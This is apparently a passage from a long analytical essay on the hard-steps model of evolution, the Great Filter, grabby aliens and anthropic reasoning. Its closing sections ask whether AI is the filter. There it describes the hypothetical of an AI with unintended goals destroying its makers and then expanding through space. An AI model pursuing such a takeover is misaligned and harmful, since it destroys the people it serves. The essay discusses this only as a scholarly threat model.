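In a post on his blog, Overcoming Bias' *Life Without Hard Steps?*, Hanson replied by distinguishing four kinds of step:

- **Enable:** some key condition has to change first, such as the amount of oxygen in the air.
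- **Delay:** a process has to run for a roughly fixed time.
- **Try-try:** evolution keeps searching for a rare solution, with a constant chance of success per unit of time. A hard step is a try-try step with a very long expected wait.
- **Try-once:** a system settles permanently into one state, which may or may not be the right one.

Mills and colleagues explain Earth's history with enabling conditions and delays. Hanson grants that this could be true of each known transition, because nobody knows enough to rule it out. He objects because of the overall pattern, in which the gaps between major transitions are roughly equal and similar to the time Earth has left. Hard try-try steps produce that pattern whenever they all succeed within a limited period. Without them, he thinks, the match between the gaps and the time left is a "remarkable coincidence". He adds that explaining the absence of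 visible civilisations would then require some very large try-once step.

The pattern is evidence for hard steps, but not strong evidence. Hanson and Watson used even spacing as a criterion for choosing candidates, so the even spacing of the popular candidates is unsurprising. The gaps also match the time left less closely than they once did. They average 0.84 billion years, which is near the older estimate of 1 billion years remaining but only about half of the 1.6 to 1.86 billion that Graham and colleagues calculated.

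Still, Mills and colleagues do not really explain why Earth's geological preparation took most of its habitable lifetime, when it could have taken a tenth of that lifetime or ten times as long. They suggest that other planets may have changed much faster. But if many had, most observers would presumably live on those planets and have a shorter history than ours.

### Combining delays with hard steps

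Watson's version of the model has room for both. After each hard step except the last, he adds a period during which the next step cannot happen. Oxygenic photosynthesis, for example, had evolved about half a billion years before oxygen built up in the air, because methane and other gases kept reacting with it. He puts the delay after eukaryotes at a billion years or more, while they diversified and, on one account, helped to set off the ice ages that preceded large animals. (Other researchers attribute those ice ages to the movement of continents.)

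If *T* is the habitable lifetime and Δ is the total delay, the expected date of the last of *n* steps becomes

(*n* × *T* + Δ) / (*n* + 1).

This is what the original model gives if the steps have only *T* − Δ in which to happen and the delays are then added back. Setting the expected date equal to the time *t* at which humans appeared, and solving for *n*, gives

*n* = (*t* − Δ) / (*T* − *t*).

We estimate the number of steps, *n*, by subtracting the delays from the time elapsed and dividing by the time left. In Watson's example, humans appear 4.56 billion years into a habitable lifetime of 5.7 billion years, which leaves 1.14 billion. Without delays, *n* is 4, but 1.5 billion years of delay reduce it to 3.06/1.14, or about 2.7. Humans count as one of the steps, so that leaves one or two earlier ones, for which Watson suggests oxygenic photosynthesis and the origin of eukaryotes.

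The answer is sensitive to both inputs. With 1.86 billion years left, the same delay gives an *n* of about 1.6. If we keep Watson's habitable lifetime but extend the delay until the air could support humans, about 400 million years ago, *n* falls below 0.5. The late arrival of humans would then no longer be evidence for hard steps, although some could still have occurred, since the delay might include an improbable origin of oxygenic photosynthesis.

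Long delays are also a problem for the Cosmic Zoo hypothesis. Bains and Schulze-Makuch give a range of 1 to 10 billion years for complex life to evolve. If planets were spread evenly over that range, about half of those with 5.7 billion years available would run out of time. Complex life would then be far from inevitable, but still enormously more common than hard-steps modellers expect.

### Looking for oxygen on other planets

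Watson agrees with Mills and colleagues that astronomers could test for hard steps by looking for oxygen, or the ozone that forms from it, on Earth-like planets around other stars. If oxygenic photosynthesis was a hard step, they may find planets with air like the early Earth's, but almost none with oxygen-rich air. If there were no hard steps, oxygen should be common on planets that are old enough. Finding it would remove one of the two strongest candidates for a hard step before humans, but it would not show that eukaryotes or intelligence evolve easily.

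But oxygen can build up without life. Starlight can split carbon dioxide, and *Oxygenated False Positive Biosignatures in Mars-like Exoplanet Atmospheres* (2026) cites models in which dry planets around M dwarfs, small stars that are the most common type in our galaxy, accumulate about as much oxygen as Earth has today. Oxygen can also build up as an atmosphere escapes into space, for instance when hydrogen from water is lost and the oxygen stays behind. *Climates of Terrestrial Exoplanets and Biosignatures* (2026) notes that such escape is particularly effective around M dwarfs.

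Finding methane alongside oxygen would make life a much better explanation. The two gases destroy each other, and methane lasts only about ten years in Earth's air, so something must keep replacing it. But Arney, Parenteau and colleagues (2026) point out in *Habitable Worlds Observatory (HWO)* that this short lifetime also keeps methane scarce, and a telescope might not detect it even on an exact copy of modern Earth. Without a methane detection, astronomers would have to rule out lifeless sources of oxygen by measuring the planet's other gases, air pressure and surface conditions.

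They could also miss oxygen that living things had produced. For about a billion years in the middle of Earth's history, the air may have held as little as 0.1 percent of today's oxygen. The best sign of life from a distance, and possibly the only one, would have been ozone absorbing ultraviolet light. Arney and colleagues think overlooking life on such planets may be a bigger problem than mistaking lifeless planets for inhabited ones.

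Observations are still far from an answer. TRAPPIST-1 e, a rocky planet in the habitable zone of an M dwarf, is one of the best targets for the James Webb Space Telescope. *JWST-TST DREAMS* (2025) used four passes of the planet in front of its star to narrow down what atmosphere it might have, but spots on the star contaminated the signal. *JWST TRAPPIST-1 e/b Program* (2025) tried to remove the contamination by comparing the planet with its neighbour, TRAPPIST-1 b. The first corrected spectra fitted a flat line better than the originals, which suggests that at least some of the apparent features came from the star. In December 2025 the researchers still did not know whether the planet has an atmosphere, and expected to need many more observations.

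NASA is planning the Habitable Worlds Observatory to find out whether Earth-like biospheres are common or rare. Suppose it examined 25 suitable planets, could detect oxygen on any that had it, and found none. We could then be 95 percent confident that fewer than about 11 percent of such planets have oxygen. That would be strong evidence against Mills and colleagues' prediction that oxygen is common or even universal, but we still would not know whether one planet in a hundred has it or one in a trillion.

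## What the dispute implies for the Great Filter, grabby aliens and AI

If complex life evolves easily, something else must explain why astronomers see no civilisations. Life may hardly ever begin, animals may hardly ever develop technology, or technological species may hardly ever get much further than we have. Only the last explanation would give us reason to worry about our own future.

### Where the filter could be

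A formula from a letter that Hanson wrote to the review Inference (2022) shows how these possibilities trade off. Let *P* be the chance that a star has a planet where life has reached our level. Let *Q* be the chance that such a planet then produces, within ten million years, a civilisation visible across its whole galaxy. The Milky Way has about 200 billion stars, so the expected number of visible civilisations in it is

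*E* = 2 × 10¹¹ × *P* × *Q*.

We see none. If *E* were 3 or more, the chance of seeing none would be at most 5 percent, so *P* × *Q* is probably below about 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹. This limits the product but not either factor alone. If one star in a thousand had produced a technological species, each would have had less than about one chance in 70 million of becoming visible, and we would have no reason to expect better odds for ourselves. If we are the only such species in the galaxy, *Q* could be close to 1.

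*P* is the chance that life begins, times the chance that it becomes complex, times the chance that complex life develops technology. Bains and Schulze-Makuch argue only that the second of these chances is high. *P* could still be tiny because of the other two, in which case nothing follows about *Q*.

Bains and Schulze-Makuch suggest the origin of life as a possible place for the Great Filter, and leave open how likely technology is. In a later Big Think article, Schulze-Makuch also considered a filter in our future. He wondered whether the traits that produce technology also lead to self-destruction, since parrots, octopuses and dolphins have been around much longer than humans without inventing weapons of mass destruction.

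The astrobiologist Charles Lineweaver, replying to Hanson in Inference, gives a reason to think that technology itself is the improbable step. On continents that human ancestors had not reached, evolution ran independently for tens of millions of years and never produced anything like human technology. He thinks "advanced life" is a category with one member, and that we have no more reason to expect it elsewhere than to expect Asian elephants there. This is again a dispute about how broadly to define an innovation, since Bains and Schulze-Makuch count functions and Lineweaver counts species. We can conclude from the continents that evolution does not reliably produce technology in tens of millions of years, but not whether it would normally take five billion years or a trillion.

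Bostrom (2008), in *Where Are They?*, explained why easy evolution would worry him. He hoped that space probes would find Mars completely lifeless. If life had begun independently on two planets of one solar system, it must have begun millions of times across the galaxy, and the filter would have to come later. Fossils of multicellular creatures would eliminate more of the possible places in our past, and a vertebrate skeleton would eliminate most of them. The more complex the life, the more likely it would be that the filter is still ahead. (The life would have to be truly independent. Centauri Dreams points out that microbes could have travelled between Earth and Mars, so life on Saturn's moon Titan would be more convincing.)

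The Cosmic Zoo argument has a similar but smaller effect. Suppose someone thinks the filter is equally likely to lie at the origin of life, in the evolution of complex life, at the development of technology, or in the future. If they become convinced that complex life evolves easily, the probability of a future filter rises from 25 to 33 percent. Finding independently evolved animals on Mars would raise it to 50 percent, because that would rule out the origin of life as well. The real filter may be spread over several steps, but the example shows how much the probability of a future filter depends on the origin of life and the development of technology, the two steps that Bains and Schulze-Makuch leave undecided.

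Mills and colleagues, who doubt there were any hard steps, are more exposed to this problem. They predict that signs of technology will be common on sufficiently old Earth-like planets. In his reply on Overcoming Bias, Hanson estimates that visibly expanding civilisations arise only about once per million galaxies. If so many planets reach our level, he argues, an extremely large try-once step must lie between that level and visible expansion. He doubts that this could be a hard step of the usual kind, because if humans expand visibly, they will probably do so in far less than a million years.

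This conclusion does not follow if planets enough like Earth are very rare, which would put the try-once step before life began. It also does not follow if visible expansion is impossible, a possibility Hanson mentions, because a species could then survive for billions of years without anyone elsewhere noticing.

### How to read an empty sky

All of this assumes that the sky really is empty. *A Less Terrifying Universe?* (2025) cites researchers who argue that the search for extraterrestrial intelligence (SETI) has covered only a small part of the possibilities. That is a good reason not to infer much from the lack of radio messages, but it is a weaker reply to Bostrom and Hanson, who are mainly concerned with civilisations that spread. Bostrom calculates that self-replicating probes travelling at a tenth of the speed of light could reach every planet in the galaxy within a couple of million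 years. A single civilisation could do this even if most others stayed at home.

Astronomers have also looked for civilisations on that scale. A survey of 100,000 galaxies, cited in Tristan Cook's *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model* (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2022), found none in which a civilisation was using more than 85 percent of the starlight. The survey could have missed a civilisation that used much less.

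Schulze-Makuch and the planetary scientist Ian Crawford reviewed the proposed explanations in a 2024 article in *Nature Astronomy*. They conclude that technological civilisations are either extremely rare in our galaxy or deliberately hiding. Schulze-Makuch explains in Big Think that they reject the alternatives because interstellar travel is possible even at the speeds of existing probes, if travellers can wait millions of years, and because self-destruction or staying at home would have to apply to every civilisation.

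The idea that civilisations are hiding has the same weakness. As Centauri Dreams quotes them, Crawford and Schulze-Makuch acknowledge that independently evolved civilisations would all have to keep the same rules, possibly for billions of years, unless one early civilisation imposed them on the rest. The civilisations would also have to conceal their waste heat and debris. Crawford leans towards the view that technological civilisations are rare, and Schulze-Makuch towards the view that they are hiding. They have bet a bottle of whiskey on whether convincing evidence of alien technology will turn up within 15 years. Crawford's view is compatible with the Cosmic Zoo claim that complex life is common, provided that hardly any of that life is technological.

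How worrying the silence is also depends on how we reason from our own existence. The self-indication assumption favours hypotheses with more observers like us, and Shulman and Bostrom (2012) show in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* that it initially favours a filter ahead of us. Suppose someone is 99.9 percent sure that only one planet in ten billion produces a technological species, and gives the other 0.1 percent to the hypothesis that one planet in a thousand does and that something later stops nearly all of these species. The second hypothesis implies ten million times as many observers like us, so the assumption turns odds of about 1,000 to 1 against it into odds of about 10,000 to 1 in favour.

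Under the self-indication assumption, the repeated origins on Earth hardly matter, because the assumption already settles the question. The biological evidence matters much more under the self-sampling assumption, by which observers should reason as if they were a random member of some group of observers that actually exist. Shulman and Bostrom add that self-indication can also make it overwhelmingly likely that we live in a computer simulation, in which case the empty sky might not be real.

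### Grabby aliens and humanity's early date

Hard steps also affect estimates of *when* civilisations appear. Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, modelled "grabby" civilisations, which expand in every direction at the same constant speed, visibly change the space they occupy and stop only where they meet one another. No other grabby civilisation can begin inside that space. The model has three parameters:

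- **The birth rate.** Humans have some chance of starting a grabby civilisation, so the modellers treat our date as typical of the dates at which such civilisations begin. This doesn't require us to become one, just as you can judge a planet's gravity from how high you could jump without jumping.
- **The speed of expansion.** Slow expanders would take up large, noticeable parts of our sky. Very fast ones would arrive soon after their light did, so most observers would see nothing until shortly before the end. Since we see nothing, the modellers infer that any grabby civilisations expand very fast.
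- **The power *n*.** The chance that a grabby civilisation has begun in a given region by time *t* grows as *t*ⁿ. The modellers base *n* on the number of hard steps, taking 6 as their middle estimate and 3 to 12 as the plausible range.

A high *n*, the number of hard steps, makes humans look early because it favors long-lived planets. A planet that stays habitable ten times as long as Earth is ten times as likely to complete one hard step, but a million times as likely to complete six. About 95 percent of stars last longer than the Sun, some roughly two thousand times longer. If their planets remain habitable, nearly all advanced life should arise in the distant future. Hanson and colleagues calculate that more than 99 percent of it would arise after today, unless both *n* is below 3 and no planet stays habitable for more than 50 billion years.

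Hanson and his colleagues explain humanity's early appearance by proposing a deadline. If grabby civilisations will soon fill the universe, no new civilisation can arise in empty space after that, so our early date is not surprising. They estimate that grabby civilisations already control 40 to 50 percent of the universe and that we would meet them in about 200 million to 2 billion years.

The model also limits how many quieter civilisations there could be. If each lasts a million years, its chance of turning grabby would have to be below about one in 10,000 for us to expect even one other civilisation to have *ever* existed in our galaxy. A galaxy with many technological species would therefore be bad news about our own chances of expanding, as in Bostrom's argument.

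What would the Cosmic Zoo change? If most of the supposed hard steps were easy, *n* would be lower. Hanson and colleagues reached 6 by combining two estimates. The 1.1 billion years that they thought Earth had left implied 3.9 steps, and the 0.4 billion years that life took to appear implied 12.5. But the date of life's origin is informative about the number of hard steps only if that origin was itself a hard step. The other estimate falls to about 2.3 if Earth has 1.86 billion years left, as Graham and colleagues think possible, and Watson's delays would reduce it further. (The *n* in the model can still exceed the number of hard steps on Earth, for example if some happened before life reached Earth or if the power for a whole galaxy is higher than for a planet.)

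With only one or two hard steps (*n* = 1 or 2), we look less early, but our early arrival can still need explaining. If planets can stay habitable for more than a trillion years, even one hard step puts humans among the earliest 1 percent, unless the model gives much more weight to larger stars. With no hard steps, civilisations would arise a fairly fixed time after their planets formed, so the extra time on very long-lived planets would add little to their chance of producing one.

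The Cosmic Zoo argument can also make the puzzle worse. Our date could be explained if planets around small, long-lived stars are unsuitable for complex life, for instance because one side always faces the star or flares strip away the air. Hanson and colleagues object that this assumes life must follow a path much like Earth's. Advanced life might instead evolve on ocean worlds, where most of these problems matter less. Bains and Schulze-Makuch's claim that many paths lead to complex life supports that objection, so although it lowers *n*, it also makes the long-lived planets harder to rule out.

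A try-once step, by contrast, multiplies every planet's chance by the same factor, so it reduces the number of civilisations without changing *n* or their relative dates. If one large try-once step replaced several hard ones, humans would look less early, and grabby civilisations might become too rare to impose a deadline.

Cook rebuilt the model with a wider range of assumptions and found that the answer depends on the method of anthropic reasoning. Under self-indication, he is almost certain that many grabby civilisations will arise in the region of the universe we could ever affect. Under self-sampling, treating us as a random pick from civilisations at roughly our stage, he is about 85 percent confident that none will, contrary to Hanson and colleagues. This figure depends heavily on whether planets around long-lived stars are habitable.

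He also argued that many hard steps and very long-lived planets are incompatible. In a simple example, half of all planets last 5 billion years, half last 100 billion, and humans appear after 4.5 billion. With three hard steps, a long-lived planet is 8,000 times as likely as a short-lived one to produce a civilisation, but the civilisation would almost always appear much later than we did. Our early appearance therefore strongly favours a single hard step.

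Hanson answered in *Cook's Critique of Our Earliness Argument* (2022) that this was his own point. He had argued that without a deadline, one has to accept either few hard steps or short-lived planets. He also objected to Cook's starting assumptions, which put the median limit on habitability at about 10 billion years, while Hanson himself puts the median planet lifetime at 5,000 billion years. When Cook tried a much higher limit, the result still favoured short-lived planets. But 60 percent of the probability fell on cases with less than one grabby civilisation per observable universe, which is too few to create a deadline.

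Hanson is right that a deadline would remove the incompatibility. But he accepts that a low *n* or short-lived planets could also explain our early date, and the evidence for fewer hard steps makes a low *n* more plausible than it was in 2021. Grabby aliens are therefore a possible explanation of our early date, but not a necessary one.

### Is AI the filter?

In *Is artificial intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare in the universe?*, the astronomer Michael Garrett (2024) proposes AI as a danger that still lies ahead. He suggests that civilisations develop superintelligent AI before they can settle several planets, and that they typically last less than 200 years as a result. Even if many civilisations arose, few would then be sending signals at any one time, which would fit the failure of SETI searches to find any.

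But Garrett's proposal explains missing signals better than missing expansion. As Cook notes, an AI with unintended goals could destroy its makers and then become a grabby civilisation itself. In Hanson's formula, *Q* counts visible civilisations whether biological beings or machines run them, so such a takeover doesn't lower it. Bostrom's reasons for expecting expansion also apply to machines, since most resources are in space. He expects AI to control the colonising probes in any case.

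For AI to be the filter, it would have to end nearly every civilisation and then nearly always fail to expand into space itself. This could happen if wars fought with AI destroyed the machines along with the people, or if the surviving systems had goals that required nothing beyond their own planet. Bostrom argues that a filter has to stop virtually all civilisations. Asteroid impacts don't qualify because some civilisations would escape them by luck. An AI catastrophe could be likely on Earth and still not stop enough civilisations elsewhere to be the filter.

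Machines might also expand without attracting attention. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) argues that the absence of galaxy-wide engineering rules out only conspicuous expansion. If so, we could infer little from the silence about whether AI replaces its makers. We would see nothing because machines spread quietly, rather than because AI had stopped civilisations from spreading.

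The empty sky is therefore weak evidence about AI catastrophe. Shulman and Bostrom report a different inference that Katja Grace drew in 2010. She argued that AI should be better than living things at crossing interstellar space, so if the self-indication assumption puts the filter ahead of us, the empty sky is evidence against AI becoming powerful enough to make the journey. Shulman and Bostrom think the simulation argument may make this point moot.

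### What evolution suggests about the difficulty of AI

How hard it is for intelligence to evolve also bears on whether human-level AI is feasible. The philosopher David Chalmers and the roboticist Hans Moravec argued that because blind evolution produced human intelligence, engineers probably can too. Shulman and Bostrom object that this overlooks Carter's selection effect, which would keep us from noticing the difficulty even if evolution produced human-level intelligence on only one inhabited planet in 10¹⁰⁰⁰.

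In one version of the argument, engineers repeat evolution on computers. Shulman and Bostrom estimated that simulating a billion years of animal nervous systems within one year would take 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴ operations per second, when the fastest supercomputer could perform 10¹⁶. Engineers could avoid much of evolution's wasted effort, but nobody knew how much computation that would save. A more modest version is only that producing intelligence cannot be extremely difficult if evolution did it without extraordinary luck. Both versions fail if evolution needed that luck.

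The selection effect guarantees intelligence only among our own ancestors, so intelligence in other lineages is evidence about how hard it is to evolve. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny wormlike animal with a very simple nervous system. Octopuses still evolved memory and tool use. Crows, whose line separated from ours about 300 million years ago, make tools and deceive one another to protect their food stores. Elephants, whose line separated from ours about 100 million years ago, may be comparable to great apes in intelligence. Intelligence at this level was probably not extremely hard to evolve from a simple nervous system.

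Intelligence might have evolved easily in octopuses and crows only because of something their common ancestor already had. Shulman and Bostrom thought that nervous systems had evolved only once, so neurons might have been very hard to evolve. Bains and Schulze-Makuch count more than one origin of nerves, which would lessen this worry. Octopus and crow brains might also work in ways that cannot be extended to human-level thought, much as a chess program cannot be turned into a general reasoner. And no other lineage provides evidence that the last step, from the intelligence of crows or elephants to that of humans, was easy.

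The timing of hard steps provides some evidence about that stretch. Shulman and Bostrom infer that at most one hard step occurred in the 6 million years since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees. Suppose there were five hard steps and the last produced humans. The other four could have occurred at any time in the preceding 4.5 billion years, so the chance that at least one of them occurred in the last 6 million years is about 0.5 percent.

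The same calculation is much less reassuring for the whole history of brains, which covers the last 600 million years. It gives a 44 percent chance of at least one hard step besides the last, and a 9 percent chance of two or more. A long run of hard steps is therefore unlikely, but a single one could have been improbable enough to make human-level intelligence extremely rare.

AI's progress now bears more directly on feasibility. The evaluation organisation METR reported in November 2026 that the length of the tasks AI models complete about half the time, measured by how long the tasks take skilled people, is growing fast.
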